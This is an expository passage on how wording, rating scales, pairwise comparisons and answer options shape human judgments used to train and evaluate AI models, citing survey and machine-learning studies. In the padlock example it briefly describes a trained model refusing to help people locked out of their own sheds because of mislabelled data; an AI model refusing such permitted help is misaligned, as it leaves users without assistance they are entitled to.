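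The stakes were small, since only one round counted toward the bonus and rejecting an unfair offer in that round cost at most 15 cents. Participants training an AI saw a picture of a webcam in every round, with a reminder that the AI was learning from them. Some may have played more fairly because they felt watched.

In the 2024 experiments, Treiman and colleagues later invited participants to play again and told them that their choices would no longer train anything. Those who had trained an AI before kept rejecting more unfair offers, which the researchers take as a sign that the behavior had become a habit. Kool said in Washington University in St. Louis' *Humans change their own behavior when training AI* (2024) that participants may not have been thinking about the future at all and "could just be taking the easy way out".

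Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025), in *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?*, gave people a selfish reason to accept unfair offers. Participants' responses taught an AI how to respond to offers, and in some cases the participants would later make offers to it themselves. In those cases, someone who wanted the most money should have accepted $2 to teach the AI to accept $2 later. Participants rejected unfair offers anyway, which the researchers interpret as intuition rather than calculation.

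These participants were all playing a game, not judging an AI's output. Still, the results suggest that a sentence about training can change what an answer means. A person who rejects $2 to teach an AI fairness may be sincere about how the AI should behave, but the choice is a poor guide to what that person would accept in ordinary life. A developer who wants a model to predict people's behavior needs answers that reflect what people would ordinarily accept, while one deciding how a model should act may prefer answers that reflect how people think it should.

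Evaluators who aren't told the purpose of a task will guess it, so leaving it out doesn't solve the problem. According to Fleisig and colleagues, over two-thirds of the crowdworkers in a 2023 survey thought knowing the purpose of a labeling task would help them. A developer can at least describe the purpose truthfully and in the same way to every evaluator.

### Choosing a principle without knowing who benefits

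What people know about their own interests can also change what a question measures. The philosopher John Rawls proposed that people should choose the principles of a just society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing what position they will have in it. In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023) applied this idea to AI in five studies with 2,508 participants.

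Each participant joined a group of four who harvested trees for money, some in dense fields and some in sparse ones. The other three were really bots. The participant had to choose the principle an AI assistant would follow when helping the group, either to help the worst-off players or to "collect as many trees as possible". The second principle mostly benefited players who already had good fields. Some participants knew which field they had when they chose, while the others found out afterwards.

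In four of the studies, the odds that people would choose to help the worst off were 2.2 to 9.3 times as high when they didn't know their own position. In one of the two largest studies, the odds were 2.6 times as high, which would turn an even split into 72% to 28%.

The fifth study changed only the wording. It dropped the descriptions and called the principles "Principle A" and "Principle B", but participants still saw bar charts of what each principle would do. The veil no longer had a significant effect. Weidinger and colleagues conclude that people need a description in words to reason effectively about the moral choice. That may be right, but with only 235 participants, the study could easily have missed an effect as small as those in the two largest studies. People behind the veil also still mentioned fairness more often when they explained their choice.

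Afterwards the researchers gave everyone a new position and asked again. In the second study, some people who had chosen to help the worst off would now lose money by doing so. Among them, 66% of those who had first chosen behind the veil kept their choice, compared with 30% of those who had known their position.

The two groups were not alike, so this result may not show that the veil produces more stable judgments. The comparison included only people whose first choice had benefited them. Many of those who knew their position had probably chosen the principle for that reason, which would explain why they dropped it when it no longer benefited them. People behind the veil could not have had that motive when they first chose. The veil's main effect may be to change the question from "What is good for me?" to "What is good for the group?", and the second is closer to what a developer wants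 to know when choosing rules for a system that many people will use.

### Abstract priorities and concrete requests

Developers also ask people what they want from AI in general. Before rating any answers, participants in PRISM used sliders to show how important it was to them that an AI system was factual, creative, safe and so on. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) compared these priorities with the ratings that 1,396 of the participants later gave to 29,347 answers.

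Of the features measured, length best predicted a high rating, though the survey had no question about length. When several models answered the same prompt, an answer that was one standard deviation longer scored about 5.6 points higher out of 100. Refusals and disclaimers lowered the rating by about 2 points per standard deviation.

People's answers to the abstract question about their priorities helped predict which models they would rate higher, but not which features of a text they would reward. Chen and colleagues first measured each quality with a simple feature of the text, such as the density of numbers and capitalized words for factuality. On average, people who cared more about a quality didn't reward its feature any more than others did. The features were poor measures, since participants didn't find answers full of names and numbers noticeably more factual. When the researchers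 instead used other participants' impressions of each model, people did give relatively higher ratings to models that were strong in the qualities they cared about.

People's concrete comments predicted how much weight they gave length in their ratings, but their relative priorities among the abstract qualities did not. Those who had asked for shorter answers in their other conversations gave length less weight, and those who had asked for longer ones gave it more.

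The evidence for the link is only suggestive. Requests made in a conversation showed no clear link to the ratings in that conversation, and the software that searched for requests found only about one in five. Longer answers may also have been better in ways that nobody measured. Knowing a person's comments added only 0.13 percentage points to the 65.8% accuracy of predicting which of two answers they would prefer, while a better general model of everyone's preferences added 1.11. Even so, a developer who wants to know how long answers should be would do better to ask people about length than to infer it from how much they value "helpfulness".

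### Four harm questions about one answer

Suppose a user writes that they have lost the key to their garden shed, and an AI system explains how to open a cheap padlock without a key. A developer who wants to know whether this answer is harmful could ask in at least four ways.

| Question | What it measures | One evaluator's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Does this answer explain how to open a lock without its key? | Whether a feature is present | Yes |
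| Does this answer break the rule "Do not help people enter property without permission"? | How the evaluator applies the rule, including any benefit of the doubt | No, it's the user's own shed |
| Should AI systems be allowed to give answers like this? | What policy the evaluator supports | Yes |
| Out of 1,000 people who get this answer, how many will use it to steal something? | What the evaluator expects to happen | About 5 |

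The evaluator hasn't contradicted herself. But if the developer records her first "yes" as "harmful", the trained model may refuse to help people locked out of their own sheds.

A second evaluator might also expect five thefts but want to stop such answers because five seems too many. The two evaluators disagree only about the policy. If the developer had only asked "Is this harmful?", the first would have said no and the second yes, and nobody could have told whether they disagreed about the policy or about how many thefts to expect.

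Later events could prove people wrong only on the fourth question, so it suits evaluators who, in Coyne's terms, supply evidence. The second suits people who stand in for the company, because the company wrote the rule. The third suits a representative group with a say of its own, but its wording needs the most care. If the developer asked whether such answers should be "forbidden", some people who would say no to allowing them would probably also say no to forbidding them.

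### What pretesting can detect

Survey researchers test their questions before using them. In a cognitive interview, a researcher asks someone what they think a draft question means and how they arrived at their answer. According to Eckman and colleagues, survey teams may spend weeks or months revising questions until most people understand them in the same way. The teams then try the survey on a small group and check how many people respond, how often they choose "don't know" and how long they take.

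An interview about the padlock could reveal that one evaluator takes "harmful" to mean "illegal", or that another thinks a "yes" will get the user banned. It could also show that people miss a definition because it is hidden behind a link. Survey respondents often ignore such links, but OpenAI's interface for InstructGPT put extra information for three of its questions in links or pop-up text.

Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter (2026), in *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning*, list pretesting among the survey practices that machine learning has yet to adopt. They also advise putting definitions on the screen, asking about one thing at a time, avoiding leading words and writing at a tenth-grade reading level or below. The 2024 paper recommended eighth grade, and its authors knew of no research on whether simpler wording improves labels.

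Interviews are much less likely to reveal an effect like forbid/allow, because each person sees one version, understands it and can give a sensible reason for the answer. To find the gap, a developer has to assign the two wordings to different people at random and compare the results. An 80% chance of detecting a gap as large as Rugg's, 62% against 46%, requires about 150 people per wording at the usual 5% significance level. A smaller gap, such as 50% against 55%, requires about 1,600 per wording, far more than the few evaluators who usually take part in a pilot.

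## Does rating give the same verdict as comparing?

A developer who wants to know which of two answers is better can ask an evaluator to compare them, or can collect an absolute rating of each and see which is higher. The two methods often produce different winners, especially when the answers are close in quality. If people had a fixed opinion of every answer, the winners would differ only because of occasional mistakes.

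### Turning ratings into preferences

In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) tested this on answers from Alpaca-7B, a small early chat model. They hired 26 people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's site for small online jobs. Half of them rated 1,000 answers one at a time, from 1 to 7. The other half saw the same answers in 500 pairs and said which answer in each pair was better or called them equal. Four people judged each item, and the main analysis combined the verdicts of three.

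The researchers then converted the ratings into preferences. If answer A had a 5 and answer B a 4, that counted as a preference for A, and equal ratings counted as a tie. The table shows the results for the 500 pairs.

| | Comparison: tie | Comparison: A better | Comparison: B better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings equal | 13.3% | 12.4% | 15.1% |
| Ratings favor A | 8.2% | 13.1% | 7.8% |
| Ratings favor B | 9.3% | 6.4% | 14.2% |

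Rating and comparing gave the same result for 40.6% of pairs. About 33% would have matched by chance, given how often each format produced a tie or a winner.

The 59.4% figure overstates the conflict, because in about 45% of pairs one format produced a tie and the other a winner. The formats produced opposite winners in only 14.2% of pairs. When both produced a winner, it was the same one about two-thirds of the time.

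Some of the disagreement must also come from differences between evaluators, because each format had its own group. Bansal and colleagues compared one person's choices between responses with the majority choice of three others, giving half a point when only one side called a tie, and found 62.7% agreement. By the same rule, the two formats agreed about 63% of the time. Combined verdicts should be steadier than one person's, so the format probably had some effect, but this experiment can't show how large it was.

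The two answers' ratings differed most when both formats picked the same winner, so the formats disagreed mostly about answers of similar quality. Bansal and colleagues think that people then judge by whichever trait matters most to them. In one of their examples, people comparing the answers preferred a dense one because the other seemed dull, while people rating them marked it down for being dense and ignoring the instructions. But the paper's abstract describes the opposite pattern, with higher ratings for denser answers, so it is unclear which traits each format favors.

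### Judging one option alone or two together

Psychologists had already found similar conflicts. In 1971 Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic asked people about pairs of gambles, one with a good chance of a small prize and the other with a small chance of a big one. For example, one gamble might offer a 90% chance of $10 and the other a 10% chance of $80. Many people would rather play the first but ask for more money to sell the second, a pattern called preference reversal. The usual explanation is that prices and prizes are both amounts of money, so people setting a price focus more on the prizes and less on the odds.

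In these experiments people gave two kinds of answer, a choice and a price. The psychologist Christopher Hsee asked for a price every time and varied only whether people saw one option or both. As Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, describes, 116 students imagined that they were studying music and wanted to spend between $10 and $50 on a second-hand music dictionary. Read the Sequences, an online collection of essays about reasoning, gives the average prices they offered:

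| | Dictionary A | Dictionary B |
|---|---|---|
| Entries | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Condition | Like new | Torn cover, otherwise like new |
| Price from people who saw only this one | $24 | $20 |
| Price from people who saw both | $19 | $27 |

People who saw only one music dictionary judged it mainly by its cover, because anyone can tell that a torn cover is a defect, but most students don't know whether 10,000 entries is a lot. People who saw both dictionaries could tell that one had twice as many entries. Hsee hypothesized that a feature that is hard to judge by itself counts for more when people can compare. The $4 gap between the two groups that each saw only one dictionary could be due to chance (p = 0.1), but the change in preference between seeing one and seeing both was highly significant.

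A later experiment tested the explanation more directly. Hsee asked 202 students about two CD changers. One had only 0.003% sound distortion but held 5 discs, while the other had 0.01% distortion and held 20. Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999), in *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options*, give the prices:

| | Less distortion, 5 discs | More distortion, 20 discs |
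|---|---|---|
| Seen alone | $212 | $256 |
| Seen together | $228 | $204 |
| Seen alone, range of distortion given | $222 | $177 |
| Seen together, range of distortion given | $222 | $186 |

Once students knew that distortion in most CD changers ran from 0.002% to 0.012%, they preferred the same machine whether they judged the machines singly or side by side. Single ratings can therefore agree much more closely with comparisons if evaluators know what counts as good and bad.

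When people don't know the range of possible values, they may give very different things nearly the same rating. Hsee and colleagues had 294 students rate a university applicant's potential from 0 to 10, based on an unfamiliar test. An applicant with 1,100 points got an average rating of 5.1, and one with 1,400 got 5.8. When students knew that 1,100 was the worst possible score and 1,400 the best, the averages were 3.0 and 8.3.

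### A flaw that shows only side by side

Suppose someone asks a chatbot why their smoke alarm chirps once a minute. Answer A is neatly laid out and tells them to change the battery, clean the alarm and press the test button. Answer B gives the same advice with two spelling mistakes, and adds that smoke alarms wear out after about ten years, so the user should check the date on the back.

An evaluator who sees only A might give it 6 out of 7, since the advice is sound and nothing seems to be missing. Another who sees only B might give it 5 because of the spelling, so A gets the higher rating. But an evaluator who sees both will pick B, because she will notice that A never mentions the alarm's age and that a user who follows A may put a new battery into an alarm that no longer detects smoke. The missing advice is like the number of dictionary entries, and the spelling is like the torn cover.

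The comparison exposes the omission in A only because B mentions the alarm's age. If neither answer had mentioned it, the two would have looked equally complete side by side. A short note on what a full answer should contain would help in both cases, much as knowing the range of distortion helped people judge the CD changers.

Professional translators also catch more errors when they see two versions. In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, Song, Riley and colleagues (2025) had the same three people judge each translation in different formats. In two of these formats, they marked errors while seeing either one translation or two. When two Chinese-to-English translations contained the same error, translators marked the same words in both 27% of the time if they saw the translations separately, and 67.5% of the time if they saw them together. When they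 saw two together, they also found serious errors of meaning that they had missed when they saw one at a time.

Practice may explain part of this improvement. Google had collected the separate judgments in 2023 for another purpose, while the side-by-side judgments date from 2024. Translators' consistency also rose from 27% to 47% on pairs they never saw together. Song and colleagues suggest that making comparisons had sharpened the translators' standards, but another year of experience could have had the same effect.

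### Is it the number or the second answer?

Evaluators who rate usually see one answer and give it a number, while those who compare see two and choose between them. There is some evidence that seeing the second answer matters more than whether the evaluator gives a number or makes a choice.

Bansal and colleagues tried a third format, which showed two answers together and asked for a rating of each. In 58% of 500 pairs, the preference implied by these ratings conflicted with the one implied by ratings of answers shown alone, although both formats used the same 1-to-7 scale. They don't report whether people or an AI system gave the new ratings, and they don't separate the effect of the format from ordinary noise.

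In Nvidia's *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), by contrast, ratings and comparisons matched closely. Evaluators always saw two answers, rated each on a five-point scale, and then said which was better and by how much. The correlation between the difference in helpfulness ratings and the strength of the preference was 0.90, where 1 would be a perfect match. But the same people gave both verdicts one after the other, and someone who has just rated A above B will probably not then choose B.

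Even so, the comparisons produced a consistent winner in 45.5% of pairs with equal helpfulness ratings. Two answers can both deserve a 3 on a five-point scale even though one is slightly better, and only a comparison records that difference.

### When the single view is the better one

In some experiments, people judge better when they see both options. In Hsee (1998), one set of dinnerware had 24 intact pieces, and another had the same 24, seven more intact pieces and a few broken ones. Among people who saw only one set, those who saw the smaller one gave it a higher value. People who saw both preferred the larger set, and they were right, since anyone can throw the broken pieces away. Similarly, people who rate AI answers one at a time could give a lower rating to an answer with extra correct advice and one dead link than to a shorter answer without the link.

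Other cases are harder to decide. Hsee and colleagues describe an experiment in which people judged ways to settle a dispute with a neighbor. When the options were shown together, 75% found $600 for themselves and $800 for the neighbor more acceptable than $500 each, but when the options were shown separately, 71% rated the equal split as more acceptable. Someone who has to live next door might reasonably care more about fairness than about another $100.

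Chatbot users normally see one answer, so a separate rating is closer to their experience and probably predicts their satisfaction better. It isn't necessarily a better guide to quality, since the user with the old smoke alarm might be happy with answer A.

Showing two answers could also draw attention to differences that don't matter. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) reports that AI judges favored assertive, wordy and flattering answers more when comparing than when rating, even when told to assess only whether the answer did what the user asked. The test didn't include people, who may behave differently. In the human comparisons that Bansal and colleagues collected, preferred and rejected answers both averaged 49.5 words.

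### Different scales, same order

The main practical argument for comparisons is that people use rating scales differently. Suppose Ana and Ben rate the same four answers from 1 to 7:

| Answer | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| W | 7 | 4 |
| X | 6 | 3 |
| Y | 5 | 2 |
| Z | 4 | 1 |

Ana is generous and Ben is strict, so Ana rates every answer three points higher than Ben does. But they would pick the same winner in each of the six possible pairs of these answers.

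Ben's and Ana's rating habits do little harm if both of them rate everything. In a large project, though, each evaluator usually sees only part of the data. If Ben gives X a 3 and Ana gives Y a 5, Y wins even if both of them think X is better. Developers can partly correct for such habits if they have enough ratings from each person. Correction is harder when one person's standards drift, so that an answer that would get a 5 on Monday gets a 4 on Friday.

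We would therefore expect people to agree more when they compare than when they rate. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, using art instead of AI answers. Unlike Bansal and colleagues, they had the same people judge in both formats. Fifteen experts judged 150 Chinese paintings on five qualities, such as composition and brush technique. Each expert rated 50 paintings from 1 to 5 and also compared them in 612 pairs. The researchers turned each expert's judgments into a ranking and measured how well the experts' rankings agreed on a scale from 0 to 1. Agreement was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings.

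The comparisons had some advantages unrelated to how the question was asked. Each painting appeared in about 24 of an expert's comparisons but got only one rating per quality, and someone who sorts 50 paintings into five grades has to leave many tied. Zhao and colleagues report that comparisons still did better when both methods used the same number of judgments. The full set of comparisons took far more judgments than the ratings did, 45,900 against 3,750.

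The gain was much smaller in translation. Song and colleagues measured agreement between translators on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. When the translators marked errors in one translation at a time, agreement was 0.22 for Chinese and 0.23 for German. When they said which of two translations was better, it was 0.24 for both languages. Song and colleagues had chosen systems of similar quality, so there was often little difference in quality to agree on.

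Listening tests also suggest that the format matters less when differences are obvious. *MUSHRA-1S* (2025) compared three rating formats for speech quality, one of which puts the recordings side by side, and all three ranked three clearly different versions in the same order. *An Extensive Analysis of the Singing Voice Conversion Challenge 2025 Evaluation Results* (2025) covers AI systems that change one singer's voice into another's. Ratings and comparisons of how natural the singing sounded correlated at 0.93, but the correlation was 0.75 for how well a system reproduced a singing style, which is harder to judge.

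### What a comparison leaves out

The winner of a comparison can still be bad, so *AVGen-Bench* (2026), a test of systems that generate video with sound, uses both comparisons and ratings. Evaluators compare two videos to judge how natural the speech is, but they rate the written text in each video separately as good, OK or poor. If both systems produced gibberish, the result of a comparison would just be a tie. Adding a "both are bad" option to the comparison can help with this.

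A reward model trained on comparisons has the same limitation. Wang and colleagues' best such model scored the answers in a standard test between −33.5 and 2.7, and these scores are meaningful only relative to those of other answers to the same request. Their model trained on ratings mostly gave scores between 0 and 4, with 4 meaning "perfectly helpful". A developer could use it to discard every answer below 3, but such a cutoff would make no sense with the model trained on comparisons.

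The Bradley-Terry gap also doesn't show how much better one answer is, because it depends only on how often people choose each answer. Suppose two answers are identical except for one typo. Perhaps 99 of 100 people choose the clean one, which gives a gap of about 4.6. If instead one answer is far more useful to most people but too technical for some, and 73 of 100 choose it, the gap is only about 1. The gap measures how predictable the choice is, so a trivial flaw that everyone notices counts for more than a serious one that some people miss.

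Graded comparisons recover part of this information, and some developers collect ratings as well. In *Command A* (2025), the technical report on a language model from the company Cohere, evaluators rate each of two answers from 1 to 5, can mark common faults, and then compare the answers on a five-point scale. Ignoring the difference between "slightly better" and "much better" didn't change the ranking of the models, but the researchers found that having both options made evaluators more confident in their verdicts.

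Collecting both ratings and comparisons takes longer, and comparing isn't always faster than rating. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), eight people judged how well captions fitted their pictures. They were not significantly faster when comparing, because reading the captions took up much of the roughly ten seconds each judgment needed. They did say that comparing felt more natural and less ambiguous.

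Zhao and colleagues combined ratings and comparisons to score their paintings. Comparisons set the order, and the paintings whose ratings the experts agreed on served as fixed points on the 1-to-5 scale. To check the result, they calculated the scores by two methods. The two sets of scores differed by an average of 0.28 without the fixed points and 0.16 with them.

### Best-worst scaling

Best-worst scaling gets several comparisons out of one question. The evaluator sees a small set of items, usually four, and picks the best and the worst. If she picks P as the best and S as the worst from P, Q, R and S, then P ranks above the other three, and Q and R both rank above S. Her two choices give the order of five of the six possible pairs, all except Q and R. She reads only four items to do this, whereas five separate comparisons would show her two items each, or ten in total.

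Each item appears in several sets. Its score is the number of times people picked it as best minus the number of times they picked it as worst, divided by the number of sets it appeared in. An item that appeared in eight sets and was picked as best in five and worst in one would score (5 − 1)/8, or 0.5. Scores run from −1 to 1.

Kiritchenko and Mohammad compared best-worst scaling with ordinary ratings in 2017. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026), which cites their work, says that best-worst scaling gives more consistent judgments of fine differences. The paper uses the method to measure how strongly language models praise their users. Evaluators picked the most and least intense praise in each of 718 sets of four sentences. The method seems sensible for this material because the sentences are short and few people could say whether a compliment deserves a 6 or a 7.

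People still disagree in this format. In *Quantification of Biodiversity from Historical Survey Text with LLM-based Best-Worst Scaling* (2025), two pairs of people used it to judge old texts about wildlife. On the 0-to-1 scale of agreement beyond chance, the pairs scored 0.56 and 0.51 when choosing the best text, and 0.62 and 0.65 when choosing the worst. The researchers think the worst was easier to spot because of the particular texts in their sample.

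The scores are also relative. An item's score depends on the items it appeared with, and evaluators must pick a best answer even when all four are terrible. Long chatbot answers would be much harder to judge in groups of four than single sentences, since an evaluator would have to keep all four in mind.

### Training reward models on ratings and on comparisons

Developers often want to know whether ratings or comparisons produce the better reward model. Earlier datasets couldn't be used to answer this because the ratings and the comparisons covered different requests and answers. Wang and colleagues had ratings and comparisons for the same requests and answers. They trained 70-billion-parameter models and tested them on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tasks in which the model must score the better of two answers higher.

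| Training data | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
| Comparisons, winner only | 91.5 |
| Comparisons, weighted by strength | 92.7 |
| Ratings first, then weighted comparisons | 93.7 |

The weighting treats a "much better" verdict roughly as if it had appeared three times in the data and a "better" verdict as if it had appeared twice. With this weighting, comparisons did about as well as ratings, and Wang and colleagues concluded that the format doesn't matter much as long as the training uses all the information evaluators gave. In early experiments, however, preferences that the researchers inferred from the ratings were worse for training a Bradley-Terry model than comparisons people had actually made.

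This result probably doesn't extend to people rating an answer without seeing another, because these evaluators saw both answers whether they were rating or comparing. RewardBench also tests only whether a model puts answers in the right order, so it doesn't measure the benefit of recording how good an answer is.

The comparisons also had unusually high agreement after filtering. Wang and colleagues dropped the tasks on which evaluators disagreed most, and then those whose average preference rounded to zero, which raised the agreement score from 0.49 to 0.88. The successor dataset, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), has 40,476 comparisons and an agreement score of 0.89. These scores are weak evidence of how often people agree before a developer removes the difficult cases.

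### Does the format change which system wins?

Bansal and colleagues thought it could. They trained one reward model on ratings and another on comparisons, both made by OpenAI's GPT-3.5. For each of 553 requests, Alpaca wrote 64 answers, and each reward model picked the one it scored highest. People then compared the chosen answers with those of an older OpenAI model. The table shows how much higher the chosen answers' win rate was than that of answers picked at random from the 64.

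| Reward model trained on | Gain when people compared | Gain when people rated |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 5.3 points | 5.0 points |
| Comparisons | 11.2 points | 4.3 points |

Training on comparisons looked twice as good as training on ratings when people compared answers, but training on ratings led by 0.7 points when people rated the answers instead. With 553 requests, chance can move a single win rate by about 4 points in either direction, so that lead is too small to show a real difference. The experiment suggests that a clear advantage in one format can disappear in the other.

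Machine translation researchers have faced this problem for two decades. Song and colleagues recount how WMT, an annual competition between translation systems, kept changing its format. In 2006, evaluators rated fluency and accuracy on five-point scales. The next year, they ranked five translations at a time because the organizers wanted better agreement among evaluators. In 2016, they returned to rating, now on a scale from 0 to 100. This format, known as direct assessment, gave reliable results if each translation received at least 15 judgments.

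Direct assessment stopped working well once translation systems became good. Evaluators rated excellent human translations below machine output, and in 2021 WMT introduced a format in which experts mark errors one by one. The new format also used better-qualified evaluators and showed them more of the surrounding text, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from changing the question.

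Song and colleagues then compared this format with a plain side-by-side choice, using ten pairs of systems. For individual passages, the two formats gave the same result only 57% of the time in Chinese and 54% in German, even though the same people judged both. Translators declared more than twice as many ties in the side-by-side format, which again explains part of the disagreement. But both formats produced the same winner in nine of the ten pairs, and in the tenth the side-by-side choice showed no significant difference.

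A developer who only wants to know which system is better can therefore often use side-by-side choices, which Song and colleagues estimate cost about a third less than marking errors. Training data need more care, because if evaluators rate each answer on its own and keep missing omissions, the reward model will learn not to penalize them.

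## How do the answer options shape the verdict?

Whether evaluators rate or compare, they have to fit their verdict into the answers the developer offers. Schwarz and Hippler (1990) argue in *Response alternatives* that people treat such answers as part of a conversation, whereas survey researchers had long thought of them as a measuring device. People assume that whoever wrote the options chose them for a reason, so they use them to work out what the question means and what a normal answer would be.

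### Points, labels and midpoints

According to Schwarz and Hippler's review, rating scales work best with about seven points, give or take two. Seven-point scales seem to do best on reliability, the share of people who can't decide, and how well people can tell the points apart. Scales also seem more reliable when every point has a verbal label, not just the two ends. The review gives no figures for these advantages, so it is unclear how much reliability a developer would lose by using, say, three unlabeled points.

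Adding many more points to a scale doesn't help if people ignore them. Gailit, Muischnek and Sirts (2025) considered 5 or 7 points too restrictive, so in *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* they had three people rate how subjective 1,000 texts were on a scale from 0 to 100. One evaluator gave 391 texts a 0 and 234 a 100, mostly using the scale to answer yes or no. The correlations between pairs of evaluators ranged from 0.53 to 0.63.

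Four months later, two of the evaluators rated 250 of the texts again. The correlation between old and new scores was 0.58 for one and 0.42 for the other. These figures probably understate the scale's reliability, because the researchers had mostly picked texts with very different scores the first time, and such a selection will include many scores made by mistake.

The numbers next to the labels also matter. Schwarz and colleagues asked German adults how successful they had been in life, on an 11-point scale from "not at all successful" to "extremely successful". When the scale was numbered from 0 to 10, 34% of people chose one of the lower six points, compared with only 13% when it was numbered from −5 to +5. Further experiments suggested that people read "not at all successful" as a lack of success next to a 0 and as outright failure next to a −5. Evaluators might likewise give a useless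 but harmless chatbot answer the lowest score if "not at all helpful" is numbered 0, but a higher score if it is numbered −5.

More people choose a middle option when it is listed than when they have to suggest it themselves, and fewer say they don't know. Schuman and Presser found that offering a middle option didn't change the balance between the two sides, but Bishop later reported several studies in which it did. If the middle option draws more people away from answer A than from answer B, it can change which answer wins.

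People also choose "don't know" more often when it is on the list, and more often still when the survey first asks whether they have an opinion. That first question may remove non-attitudes (answers given without a real opinion), but it may also screen out real opinions. In one experiment, everyone who had said they had no opinion still answered the general question that followed. Schwarz and Hippler think the first question had led people to expect something harder. Some of the later answers may have been non-attitudes, so the experiment doesn't show how many real opinions such a question screens out.

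Developers who want several labels for one item can offer a list of boxes to tick or ask a yes-or-no question about each label. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter recommend separate questions, because people who see a list are more likely to stop after the first one or two boxes that fit. In a 2023 experiment they describe, evaluators found more hate speech and more offensive language in tweets when the two questions were on separate screens. Across the experiment's five layouts, between 52% and 59% of labels were "offensive" and between 27% and 34% were "hate speech", according to Eckman and colleagues' 2026 course on data collection. One drawback of separate questions is that some people tend to say yes to whatever they are asked.

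### How the range suggests what is normal

In 1985 Norbert Schwarz and colleagues published *Response scales*, which describes two experiments on how long people watch television. In the first, 132 adults reported their daily viewing on one of two scales. Schwarz and Hippler give the results:

| Low range | Share | High range | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to ½ hour | 7.4% | Up to 2½ hours | 62.5% |
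| ½ to 1 hour | 17.7% | 2½ to 3 hours | 23.4% |
| 1 to 1½ hours | 26.5% | 3 to 3½ hours | 7.8% |
| 1½ to 2 hours | 14.7% | 3½ to 4 hours | 4.7% |
| 2 to 2½ hours | 17.7% | 4 to 4½ hours | 1.6% |
| More than 2½ hours | 16.2% | More than 4½ hours | 0.0% |

Only 16.2% of people given the low range of answer options said they watched more than 2½ hours of television a day, compared with 37.5% of those given the high range. Few people remember every evening they spent watching television, so they have to estimate. They seem to have assumed that the middle of the scale was typical and placed themselves around it. The effect disappeared when people could first refresh their memory with a TV guide, and it was larger when they reported someone else's habits, which they knew less about.

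The range also affected what people concluded about themselves. Those given the low range, whose answers therefore fell nearer the top of the scale, said television played a larger part in their leisure time. In the second experiment, with 79 employees, those given the low range were less satisfied with the variety of things they did. Experienced doctors were also more likely to suspect a serious illness behind a symptom that occurred "twice a week" if they saw this answer on a scale of low frequencies.

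Suppose a company asks users how often its coding agent made a serious mistake last month. One version of the survey has options from "never" to "more than 3 times", and the other from "fewer than 5 times" to "more than 20 times". Users would probably report more mistakes on the second scale. They might also count different things, because the higher numbers suggest that small mistakes count as serious. Schwarz and colleagues found this change in interpretation when they asked people how often they felt "really annoyed". People given the low-frequency scale later described more extreme annoyances as typical. The company could avoid suggesting a range by asking for a number and giving an example of a serious mistake, or let users look through the agent's log first.

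### The missing option in the Moral Machine

People are unlikely to report an opinion that isn't among the options, even when they can tick a box marked "other". This problem is central to a dispute about the Moral Machine, an online experiment that asked over two million people whom a self-driving car should save in an unavoidable accident. Each scenario offered two outcomes, such as killing an elderly pedestrian or killing a child. The results, published in 2018, suggested that the public wanted cars to save the young before the old and, to a lesser degree, women before men and high-status people before low-status people.

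Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, suspected that people had expressed these preferences because they had no way to ask for equal treatment. They put eight simpler questions to 2,352 people in the United States and Britain. About half had to choose which group the car should kill and which it should save. The others could also choose to "treat the lives of" both groups "equally". On the question about men and women, 87.7% of those who had to pick a group saved the women, while 97.9% of those who could choose equal treatment did so.

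The two figures are compatible. Someone who thinks a car should ignore gender still has to choose an option, and a faint preference is enough to decide which one. The forced choice therefore shows which way people lean, but not how strongly or whether they want a car to act on that preference.

Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, who ran the Moral Machine, replied in the same issue of *Nature*. They accepted that participants could not explicitly ask for equality, but pointed out that anyone who wanted cars to ignore age could have ignored it when choosing, because the scenarios also differed in other ways. If millions had done so, the results would have shown that age was unimportant.

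Awad and colleagues also objected to Bigman and Gray's wording. The first two options said whom the car would "kill", but the third did not use the word. They noted that "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people" would have described the third option equally well. In a second study, Bigman and Gray had used a more neutral version, in which the car decides who to save and who to kill without considering personal features. Support for equality was 16 to 27 percentage points lower on half of the questions, though some of that drop could be due to the second study's different kind of sample. Even so, 92.6% wanted the car to ignore gender, and 84.7% wanted it to ignore status. The main exception was that 53.1% wanted to save people who obeyed the law before people who broke it.

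Awad and colleagues then released data from a part of the Moral Machine that did allow equal treatment. After 13 scenarios, users could set a slider for each feature, such as age, which had a baby at one end and an elderly person at the other. The midpoint meant equal treatment. Among the 585,531 users, this was the most common setting for gender, fitness and status, although the same users had favored people of high status in the scenarios. But most users still clearly wanted to save the young, the law-abiding and the larger group.

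Both sides found that the forced choice had produced a preference about status that people didn't endorse, but they still disagree about age. About 80% of Bigman and Gray's participants wanted the car to treat children and the elderly equally, and even a drop of 27 points would leave just over half. The slider responses suggest the opposite, but each slider started at the software's estimate of the user's preference, which may have influenced where people left it. The users had also just decided which lives to save in 13 scenarios.

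### Several acceptable answers, one winner

A format that asks for a single winner can hide that people would have accepted more than one answer. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of when Malaysia became independent. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957 and formed Malaysia with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore in 1963, so a Malaysian could reasonably accept either year.

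Chua and colleagues had 20 Malaysians judge AI answers to 107 prompts on topics such as religion, language and work. Each prompt had three answers from different models, and three people marked each answer as acceptable or not. They could accept any number of the answers, including all or none.

| Result | Share |
|---|---|
| Prompts where a majority accepted two or three answers | 79% |
| Prompts with no single most accepted answer | 41% |
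| Times a person accepted more than one answer | 70% |
| Times a person rejected all three | 1.9% |

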